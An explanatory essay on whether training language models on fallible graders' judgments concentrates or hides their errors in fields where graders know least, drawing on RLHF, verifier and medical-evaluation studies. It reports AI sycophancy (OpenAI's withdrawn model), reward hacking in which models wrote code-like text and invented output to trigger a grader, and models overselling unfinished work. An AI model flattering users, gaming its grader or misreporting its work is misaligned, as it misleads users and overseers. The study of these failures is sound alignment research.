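# Do model errors concentrate where evaluators have the least expertise?

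## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then have graders score the models' answers and train the models further to produce answers that score well. Most graders are better in some fields than in others, so a person who spots a wrong date in a history answer may miss a wrong dose in a medical one. The question is whether the mistakes of a model trained this way concentrate in the fields its graders know least.

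### How training on judgments works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses ratings to train a model. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating combines whether a response is correct, helpful and safe with whether users like it.

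Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a common version of the update in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the update compares each score with the group's average. If the grader gives three of eight answers a 1 and the other five a 0, the average is 0.375. The update makes the three accepted answers more likely, because they score 0.625 above the average, and the five rejected answers less likely, because they score 0.375 below it. (The usual formula also divides these differences by the spread of the scores.) If one of the accepted answers is wrong, the update still reinforces it as much as the two correct ones. If the grader accepts all eight answers or none, every score equals the average, so the update has no differences to use.

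The grader can be a person, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare answers and pick the better one. Because people are slow, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and score answers during training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the answer people choose is often better than the alternative but still incorrect, since both answers can be wrong.

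Another option is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, sometimes against a checklist written for the prompt. A judge that does not see the correct answer is called "reference-free". The cheapest grader to run is an answer key, where a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a model judge costs under a cent.

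Ordinary users can act as graders too. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to its training signals. The resulting model was noticeably more sycophantic (it pleased users at the expense of accuracy and good sense), and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI concluded that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

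Showing that any of these graders is mistaken requires a better verdict to compare it with. The gold label is the best available verdict on whether an answer is correct, and it comes from an answer key or from experts with enough time. Gold labels can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. They also cover a study in which researchers collected answers that a model had supposedly got wrong and found that 16.4% were right.

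### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

If a grader scores 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong by the gold label, its true-positive rate is the share of the 60 right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of the 40 wrong answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report both rates for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A model judge had a true-positive rate of about 84% and a false-positive rate of about 34%. At those rates it would accept about 50 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, so about a fifth of the answers it rewarded would be wrong. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected about 10% of the right ones, so it would reward about 54 of the 100 answers, all of them right.

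Both rates can change with the field, even for the same grader. According to the same survey, rule-based checkers accept around nine in ten right answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% of them on general science questions. So "where the grader is weak" can mean a field where it accepts wrong answers or one where it rejects right ones, and the effects on training differ. The model learns mistakes from wrongly accepted answers, but mostly learns nothing, or learns slowly, from wrongly rejected ones.

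### Concentration, migration and concealment

People who say that training "pushes errors to where nobody looks" may be making any of three claims. Each needs different evidence and can be true while the other two are false.

- **Concentration**: a larger share of all remaining errors lies where graders are weak, even if errors fall everywhere.
- **Migration**: the error rate where graders are weak rises in absolute terms because of training.
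- **Concealment**: errors become harder for graders to notice, whether or not they become more numerous.

Suppose a pupil does 100 sums and translates 100 sentences into French each week for homework. The parent who checks the work is good at arithmetic and knows no French, but uses a dictionary to catch misspelt words.

| | Wrong sums | Wrong sentences | French share of all mistakes | Wrong sentences the parent catches |
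|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10 of 20 |
| Concentration only | 4 | 16 | 80% | 8 of 16 |
| Migration only | 40 | 30 | 43% | 15 of 30 |
| Concealment only | 20 | 20 | 50% | 2 of 20 |

For concentration, suppose the pupil works hardest on whatever the parent corrects. Both subjects improve, but arithmetic improves much faster, so most of the remaining mistakes are in French. For migration, suppose the parent starts to reward speed. The pupil rushes and French gets worse, though arithmetic worsens more. For concealment, suppose the pupil also gets the dictionary and fills the gaps with real French words that mean the wrong thing. The number of mistakes hasn't changed, but the parent's false-positive rate in French has risen from 50% to 90%, even though the parent is just as careful as before.

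The migration case is contrived because real migration will nearly always bring concentration with it. Training normally lowers errors where graders are strong. If errors also rise where graders are weak, and the mix of tasks stays the same, the share of errors in those weakly graded areas has to rise. Concentration, however, can occur without migration. It is the easiest of the three to produce and the least alarming, since any improvement that is faster in well-checked fields will produce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of systematic errors in automatic graders, notes that in the extreme case, where a grader rejects every answer from one field, training there can at best plateau. Other fields can still improve.

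A count of errors by field cannot by itself show that training caused errors to concentrate in the subjects graders find hard. Those subjects are often hard for models too, so a model may have made most of its mistakes there from the beginning.

### The hypothesis in its clearest recent form

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) put the idea most directly in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The four authors, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examine a plan to let AI agents take over more and more of the research meant to keep later, more powerful AI systems safe. Setting aside sabotage, they worry that honest agents would still produce convincing research with mistakes that nobody notices.

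One of their reasons is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges, but on some tasks research can look correct and still be wrong. Feedback reduces the mistakes that judges notice and leaves alone, or even rewards, the ones they miss (the arithmetic of selection makes this step precise). The remaining mistakes are "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch".

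That is a concentration claim. Bowkis and colleagues also raise the possibility of concealment, writing that the pressure "could also make errors harder and harder to spot over time". They do not assert migration. They come closest when they suggest that AI-produced research might contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research would, but this compares machines with people, not a model before and after training. Their claim also concerns kinds of mistake, whatever the field. Applying it to fields of expertise requires a further premise, that the mistakes reviewers miss lie mostly in subjects they know little about. That seems likely, but specialists also miss mistakes in their own subjects, for example when they are tired.

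Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people can still judge some of them very well. For example, hardly anyone can write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people rarely get it wrong. The tasks at risk are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it.

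The word "systematically" matters because random grading errors would tend to average out over many judgments. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but low in bias, while data from model judges are biased but low in noise. On hard-to-supervise tasks, as Bowkis and colleagues define them, human data are not low in bias. A somewhat wider term, "hard-to-check", is also useful for tasks whose results neither a program nor a quick expert review can reliably verify. A two-hundred-page proof in ordinary prose is hard to check in this sense, even though the task is clearly defined.

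A single task can also have both crisp and fuzzy parts. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out in a reply to Leike that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy decisions along the way, such as what to plot or which patterns are worth mentioning. A reviewer cannot separate these decisions from the rest of the work and check them on their own.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for all of this but ran no experiment. The observations they cite, such as Ryan Greenblatt's on models that oversell unfinished work, show that models make errors on hard tasks, but not that training caused those errors. Bowkis and colleagues also grant that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

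### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

The main opposing view is that training a model on enough tasks with checkable answers will largely fix its weak spots, because the skill will carry over to other tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took this position in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," and supported the view with an analogy to early OpenAI models. GPT-1, which learned from a narrow body of literary text, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web, did. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it broadens from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He still had some doubt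 about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

If Amodei is right, migration becomes hard to believe in, but concentration remains plausible. If errors fall by 80% in checkable fields and by 40% in other fields, the other fields' share of the remaining errors grows.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that models' skill at writing, the usual evidence for carry-over from mathematics to fuzzy tasks, does not show carry-over. People can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on it directly. The skill more likely came from that training, or from models criticising their own drafts, than from mathematics. Hard-to-supervise tasks lack such a reliable training signal.

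*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests part of this on small open models by varying the training prompts and the grader separately. On mathematics and code, models trained on chat prompts with a reward model did nearly as well as models trained on mathematics with a verifier. Gains on open-ended prompts required a reward model, and with a verifier they levelled off whatever the training prompts were. This counts against the idea that training on checkable tasks is enough by itself. However, the models had only a few billion parameters and gave single replies without extended reasoning, so they were very different from the systems Amodei was describing. Open-ended chat is also closer to the bus example than to the aether example.

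Pfau gives a reason why carry-over might weaken over time. Human writing currently links checkable work to the judgments around it, as when mathematicians publish explanations along with their proofs. Once models work beyond what people can do, that link weakens, and training has to rely more on preference data, which is much less reliable.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody can directly observe whether skill has carried over to a task that nobody can grade. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite Bowkis and colleagues and deliberately study ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can score. Their AI agents found training methods whose gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. Optimising against a single benchmark did not produce this transfer, which fits Amodei's point about breadth.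 However, the study tested transfer only to tasks that can be graded.

To get around this obstacle, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist cannot. The specialist's verdict serves as the gold label and the non-specialist stands in for the weak grader, so researchers can count the errors that the non-specialist misses.

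## Why selection by a fallible grader leaves the errors it misses

Bowkis and colleagues argue qualitatively that feedback removes the mistakes judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. Simple arithmetic shows when errors only become more concentrated and when they also increase in number.

Filtering is the easiest kind of training to analyse. A model writes many answers, a grader accepts some, and the developer trains the model to imitate those. If the model imitates them perfectly, its new error rate is the error rate among the accepted answers.

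Take 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a grader with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. It accepts 63 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. The odds of a right answer were 70 to 30, or 2.33, and they are now 63 to 3, or 21. The filter has multiplied them by 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. The same holds for any starting point and any pair of rates:

odds of a right answer after selection = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

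This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. It assumes that the grader's chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is right, an assumption that fails in cases discussed later.

### Two fields that start level

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers wrong in both history and medicine. The history grader has the rates given above. The table also shows two possible medical graders, one lax and one misled.

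| Grader | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Error rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.9 | 0.1 | 63 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Medicine, lax | 0.9 | 0.6 | 63 | 18 | 22.2% |
| Medicine, misled | 0.6 | 0.8 | 42 | 24 | 36.4% |

With the lax grader, medical errors fall by about a quarter, but history errors fall much further. If the model then answers equally many questions in each field, medicine's share of all errors rises from 50% to 83%, so errors concentrate in medicine without migrating there. The misled grader might be someone who rewards confidence in medical answers when the wrong ones happen to sound more confident. With this grader, the medical error rate rises from 30% to 36.4%, which is migration.

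Repeating the filter widens the gap between history and medicine. After three rounds at the same rates, the error rate is below 0.1% in history and 11% in medicine under the lax grader, so medicine accounts for over 99% of the remaining errors. Under the misled grader, half of all medical answers are wrong after three rounds.

Sampling more answers until the grader accepts one is subject to the same rule. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues that false positives limit the accuracy of this kind of resampling, regardless of how much computing is used. In the example, the limit with the lax grader is 77.8%, however many attempts the model needs.

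### Youden's index

Youden's index (J) is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Errors in a field fall when J is positive and rise when it is negative. J is 0.8 for the history grader, 0.3 for the lax medical grader and −0.2 for the misled one. A grader who tosses a coin or accepts everything has a J of zero.

In theory, the sign of J also determines the direction of reinforcement learning. In Gupta and Joshi's analysis, a wrong answer earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and a right answer earns that rate plus J. The update uses only differences from the group's average reward, so J is the model's only learning signal, and the model learns nothing when J is zero.

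Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what follows over a whole training run. They treat a model's answers to one prompt as a few recurring approaches, some right and some wrong. With one of each, the share of wrong answers, p, changes over time as

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the scores. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero. If J is negative, p grows towards one. Noise in the grader changes how fast this happens but not where it ends, hence the paper's title.

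They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
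| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |

Training with a grader only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The two rows with J = 0.3 have different results because false positives did more harm than false negatives. The odds rule gives the same ranking, since a grader that never accepts a wrong answer leaves no errors among the accepted ones, while the other grader multiplies the odds of a right answer by only 1.4. The equation also gives this ranking at the start of training, because a grader that accepts few answers produces a small spread σ, which makes the push towards right answers more than twice as strong. The equation reverses the ranking late in training, but these runs were too short to show it.

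Even if noise affects only the speed of learning, the theory implies that longer training would reduce errors without ending their concentration. Late in training, the remaining error rate is proportional to 1/J for graders with the same true-positive rate. Other things equal, medicine under the lax grader would have 2.7 times as many errors as history (0.8 divided by 0.3), or 73% of the total, however small the total became.

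Developers also stop long before that point, and many add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that, with such a penalty, training settles at an error rate above zero, which is lower than the starting rate if J is positive and higher if J is negative. When the penalty is strong, the improvement is proportional to J/σ. With the example's numbers, history would improve about 2.2 times as much as medicine, and then both would stop improving.

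### Concealment without persuasion

So far each grader has been equally likely to accept any wrong answer in a field, but real mistakes vary in how easy they are to spot. Suppose half of the 30 wrong answers contain an obvious error, which the grader accepts 10% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which it accepts 90% of the time. On average, it then accepts 1.5 answers with obvious errors and 13.5 with subtle ones. Selection has raised the share of errors that are subtle from 50% to 90%.

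If the same grader judged the surviving errors afresh, it would accept 82% of them, up from 50% at the start. Selection has caused this concealment without the model learning anything about persuasion. In general, the false-positive rate on the surviving errors rises by the variance of the acceptance probabilities divided by their mean (here 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 0.32). Selection therefore causes a lot of concealment when the grader usually catches some errors and usually misses others, but none when it is equally likely to miss every error.

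In the same example, if the grader accepts 90% of right answers, the overall error rate falls from 30% to 19.2%, but subtle errors rise from 15% of all answers to 17.3% of accepted ones. The grader accepts subtle errors and right answers at the same rate, so the share of subtle errors grows only because the grader rejects obvious errors more often. A field's overall error rate rises only if the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, but one kind of error becomes more common whenever the grader accepts it more often than the average answer, which here means more than 78% of the time.

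Further rounds of selection would remove the last obvious errors and then stop helping, leaving 17.6% of answers wrong. The average J in this example is 0.4, well above zero. The conclusion that a positive J eventually drives errors to zero therefore depends on the grader treating all wrong answers alike.

Unit tests are an extreme case of a grader that catches some errors and misses others, because a test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks with about three tests each, and used about a hundred more tests per task to find false positives, meaning wrong programs that the original tests accepted. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and noted which tasks had false positives. These results predicted where training would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation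 of 0.80. The share of false positives was 44 percentage points higher on the tasks that had them before training than on the tasks that didn't.

The pattern looks like selection rather than a learned exploit, because the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs and the share of false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 in a follow-up. This is good evidence that accepted errors occur where the grader is weak, but also evidence against errors migrating there during training in this setting. The damage was slight, since models trained on the larger set of tests instead did only 0.2 points better on new problems. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang's audit confirmed real bugs in only about 48% of the supposed false positives for the main model.

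### Picking the best of many answers

Many graders give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation q. The grader's score is the true quality plus an independent error, which is also normally distributed with mean zero but has standard deviation e.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √(q² + e²), so the winner's expected score is c × √(q² + e²), where c is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.77 for 16 draws, 2.51 for 100). Only part of a high score reflects quality. On average the fraction is q²/(q² + e²), and multiplying the two gives the winner's expected true quality:

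c × q² ÷ √(q² + e²)

With 16 answers and q = 1, a good grader (e = 0.5) picks a winner that on average scores 1.97 and has a true quality of 1.58. A poor grader (e = 2) picks one that scores 3.95 and has a true quality of 0.79, which is twice the score for half the quality. If the two graders worked in different fields, anyone who compared the fields by score would wrongly conclude that the model was better in the one with the poor grader.

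Both winners still beat the average answer. Independent noise can remove most of the benefit of selection, but it cannot make selection harmful. Selection can do harm only if the grader's errors correlate negatively with quality. If their covariance is k, the q² in the formula's numerator becomes q² + k, which is negative when k is below −q². This is the continuous counterpart of a negative J.

### Random and systematic errors

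*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* defines a grading error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and as systematic if the probability also depends on the question or the answer's content. By this definition, a grader who knows no medicine makes systematic errors, even if they guess on every medical question.

A grader's errors can be tied to the question or to the answer. When the prompts are fixed, a model cannot turn a medical question into a history question to get laxer grading, but it can change how its answer looks. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

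*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes experiments that introduced different kinds of error into a grader while models learned to add and subtract decimals. Flipping verdicts at random mostly delayed learning. Rejecting right answers in one common format also mostly delayed it, because the models switched to another format. Accepting answers that were close but wrong stopped progress early. Within about 50 steps, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1, so the grader's verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

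With a correct grader, accuracy was 85.6%. It levelled off at 64.3% when the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and ended at 0.6% when the word was "python". The models could put "Certainly" in front of a genuine calculation, but they earned the "python" reward by writing code-like text and inventing its output. The grader's overall error rate did not predict the damage. A grader that accepted near misses on one side of the true answer could make accuracy collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau.

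Even errors with no trigger may average out only partly. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between the grading errors within a group. At that correlation, eight answers carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The errors clustered most for answers with square roots or intervals and hardly at all for answers with units. Xin notes that some prompts are harder than others, which could produce part of the correlation.

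Lack of expertise is likely to produce systematic errors, and Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a formal reason. In their model, a grader values certain features of an answer, such as the correctness of a proof. The true value of the answer is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the grader cares about it. The score is the same sum with the features the grader believes are present. The error is therefore

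sum over features of (believed strength − actual strength) × value

In an early experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They were right to reward grasping, but they were wrong about whether the hand had done it.

A grader who cannot follow a proof still has to judge whether it is correct. If all proofs look alike to the grader, that judgment carries no information and J is zero. If the grader judges by tone or layout, the result depends on whether wrong proofs look better than right ones. Ignorance alone therefore predicts concentration, but migration also requires wrong proofs to look better than right ones.

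### When effort moves to what is measured

The filter treats each field separately. But a model often has a limited resource to divide, such as the length of an answer or the capacity of a small network, so rewarding one quality may leave less for another. Economists studied this problem in employees long before language models.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only some of what a worker does. Their leading example is paying teachers by test scores. Tests measure basic skills, and critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task (t₁) and an unmeasured one (t₂), and both efforts enter a personal cost C. Since nothing rewards the unmeasured task, the teacher does it only up to the point where a little more would start to feel costly.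 Raising the reward for the measured task then changes the unmeasured effort by

change in t₂ = −(C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) × change in t₁

C₁₂ is how much more tiring an extra hour on one task makes an extra hour on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes tiring as hours on it increase. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, two extra hours of test preparation take one hour away from everything else. If C₁₂ is negative, practice at one task makes the other easier, so the unmeasured work increases too.

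They also prove that the best contract sometimes includes no performance pay. In their example, a client can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not how careful the work is. If the contractor can shift attention freely between the two and a careless job is worthless, any bonus for punctuality does more harm than good, and a fixed wage is best. The result assumes that contractors will do some work without a bonus. Language models do not find work tiring, so the theory applies to them only where rewarding one quality uses up something that another quality needs.

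*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) keeps the scarcity but drops the worker's preferences. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a constraint limits how much of everything there can be. The person gives a machine a proxy goal that includes only some of these attributes. If the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the room this frees under the constraint to raise an included attribute.

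Their example is a feed of recommended content with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If each starts at 5, a machine that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

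A second theorem says when such losses are unlimited. For any level of value, however low, the optimisation ends below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given value must be compact.)

This is migration in the strictest sense, since the omitted attributes get worse in absolute terms. But the assumptions are strong. The proxy gives the omitted attributes no weight, and the machine optimises to the limit in a world where every gain eventually requires a loss elsewhere. By contrast, a half-trained model can usually improve at medicine without getting worse at history. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the machine keeps the omitted attributes fixed, and that under some further conditions a person can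 avoid it by continuing to update the proxy.

### When the prediction fails

Shared skill is the most important exception. A model that learns from history questions to check its sources may make fewer medical errors whatever the medical grader does. In the economists' terms, C₁₂ is negative, and Amodei expects training on checkable tasks to have this effect. Shared skill can outweigh the effect of a mildly misled grader and so keep errors from migrating to medicine, but they will still concentrate there unless medicine improves in proportion to history.

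A model's earlier training can also outweigh the sign of J. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J was zero, so the model should have learned nothing. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test questions. The theory has also been wrong in the other direction. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of its rewards, although J was still 0.4.

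A grader's blind spot also does no damage if the model never makes the mistakes the grader would miss, because selection can only reinforce answers the model produces. In Rad and colleagues' equations, an approach that starts with zero probability stays at zero. This protection may not last, since a later model may be capable of mistakes that an earlier one never made.

Some grading errors are harmless and some even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them by their effect on training. If a grader overrates a bad answer but still scores it below average, the model will generally move away from it anyway. An error on an answer the model is very unlikely to give makes almost no difference, although the paper's guarantee of this weakens quickly as training gets longer.

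The helpful errors are low scores for mediocre answers. A model that often produces half-right answers and seldom fully right ones can get stuck, because each update strengthens answers that are both common and better than average. A grader who wrongly gives the half-right answers a low score can help it improve. So a strict non-specialist who rejects a medical answer with one visible flaw might sometimes train a better model than a specialist who gives partial credit. By the same reasoning, overrating a poor answer can also slow training, even when the score is too low to make that answer the model's final choice.

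Shang and colleagues proved these results for a simplified model that answers a single question and receives exact updates. They also built measures of reward-model quality that count only the harmful errors. For models trained with RLHF, these measures usually predicted final performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

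## Where human and model graders are weakest

Whether selection only concentrates errors in a field or also adds to them depends on the graders who work there. Researchers have measured real graders' performance mainly in medicine, mental health and law, usually with small samples and rarely with training in mind.

### Knowledge, time and sight

A grader can miss a mistake because they lack knowledge, lack time, or can't see what the model did. Suppose an AI agent reports that it searched a database of drug interactions and that two medicines are safe together, when they are not. A layperson may not know that the combination is dangerous. A pharmacist would know, but might overlook it at the end of a long shift. Neither can tell whether the agent ran the search if they see only its report.

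More time would help the pharmacist, but it would help the layperson only as far as they can look up what they don't know. Neither time nor knowledge makes up for not seeing what the agent did. If an agent that ran the search and an agent that skipped it write the same report, a grader who sees only the report has to give both the same score.

Time is a poor substitute for knowledge, and the best-known evidence is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts answering questions in their own field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. Models have since outscored both groups, but this doesn't improve people's ability to grade them.

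However, GPQA tested how well people answer questions, and checking a worked solution can be easier than producing one. The experts also got a third of the questions wrong, so one expert's judgment is a poor gold label for questions this hard.

### Laypeople and medical answers

One medical study comes close to measuring how often lay graders accept accurate answers and how often they accept inaccurate ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Four physicians judged 44% of the answers to be of low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers, a mix of accurate AI answers, inaccurate AI answers and answers from HealthTap's doctors, without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, and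 87% of the inaccurate ones.

If these are the true-positive and false-positive rates, Youden's index, the difference between them, is 0.08. Filtering answers with such graders would multiply the odds of an accurate answer by only 1.09, cutting the share of inaccurate answers from 44% to 42%.

Developers often ask people to compare two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, which might reveal smaller differences. But the trustworthiness ratings here were also close, averaging 4.26 on a five-point scale for accurate answers and 4.06 for inaccurate ones. Given the spread of the ratings, and assuming they were normally distributed, a random accurate answer would outscore a random inaccurate one only about 56% of the time.

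Another remedy would be to discount verdicts that graders are unsure of, but this works only if graders are less confident when they are wrong. In a companion experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time and were about as confident when wrong as when right. That experiment tested judgments of authorship, though, and people may be better at recognizing when they lack the medical knowledge to judge an answer.

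These laypeople were weak graders, but their slight preference was in the right direction. If models were trained on their verdicts, we would therefore expect errors to concentrate in medicine but not to migrate there. Their ratings of the doctors' own answers are less reassuring. They called only 81% of these answers valid, a significantly lower share than for the accurate AI answers, and found them harder to understand. Some were terse and full of typos. Yet physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI answers as a whole. The laypeople seem to have judged the doctors' answers less valid because they were poorly written.

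The figures may overstate how gullible the laypeople were, because the physicians' gold labels may be too harsh. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians' verdicts on it were "maybe" or worse, so not all of these answers were plainly wrong. The physicians also knew they were rating an AI, and Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who didn't know gave AI answers higher marks.

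*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared laypeople's and physicians' ratings of newer models. Three models each answered the same 30 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which answer.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
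| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians clearly distinguished between the models and laypeople hardly did. The lay ratings of trustworthiness fit that conclusion (3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.91 for Claude), but the lay ratings of actionability, meaning whether an answer gives clear steps to take, do not. On actionability, laypeople ranked the models in the same order as physicians did on accuracy, with scores at least as far apart. They ranked the models in the opposite order on ease of understanding.

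So what a developer asks laypeople to rate may matter as much as what the laypeople know. In this sample, rewarding actionability would have favoured the most accurate model, while rewarding ease of understanding would have favoured the least accurate. Among ChatGPT's answers, too, the ones that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. With only three models, the match between actionability and accuracy could easily be luck. The study also did not ask laypeople to judge accuracy, so it cannot be used to estimate their false-positive rate.

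An AI assistant can help a non-expert look things up, but the non-expert then has to judge the assistant's answers too. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave users of a business software platform two timed tests about the product, with an AI assistant available. Among the 13 people in the analysis, experts were more likely to recognise and ignore things the assistant had made up, while non-experts often did not. This is the researchers' impression, and they gave no counts. On questions where they consulted the standard assistant, novices scored 49% and experts 68%, but the experts also knew more to begin with.

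Graders in a hurry may prefer different answers, as well as check them less carefully. Li and colleagues also tried a second version of the assistant that gave novices longer explanations with examples. During the test, participants as a group found its answers slightly harder to understand than the standard ones. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers at their own pace, they found the longer ones easier to understand in 86% of cases, though four people are too few to prove much.

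### When specialists disagree

Hiring specialists solves the problem only if they agree on what a good answer is, and in mental health they may not. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four models to invented messages from people in difficulty. Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales.

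The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. The scores ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers (how clear an answer is about the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening.

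Interviews explained the lowest figure. One psychiatrist gave a high mark for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2. A colleague was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that this colleague rated 4.

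The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the answers that could do the most harm, those that risked reinforcing hallucinations (here the psychiatric symptom) or supporting suicidal thoughts. The average deviation was 0.60 points for both, modestly higher than the 0.46 for ADHD, where they disagreed least.

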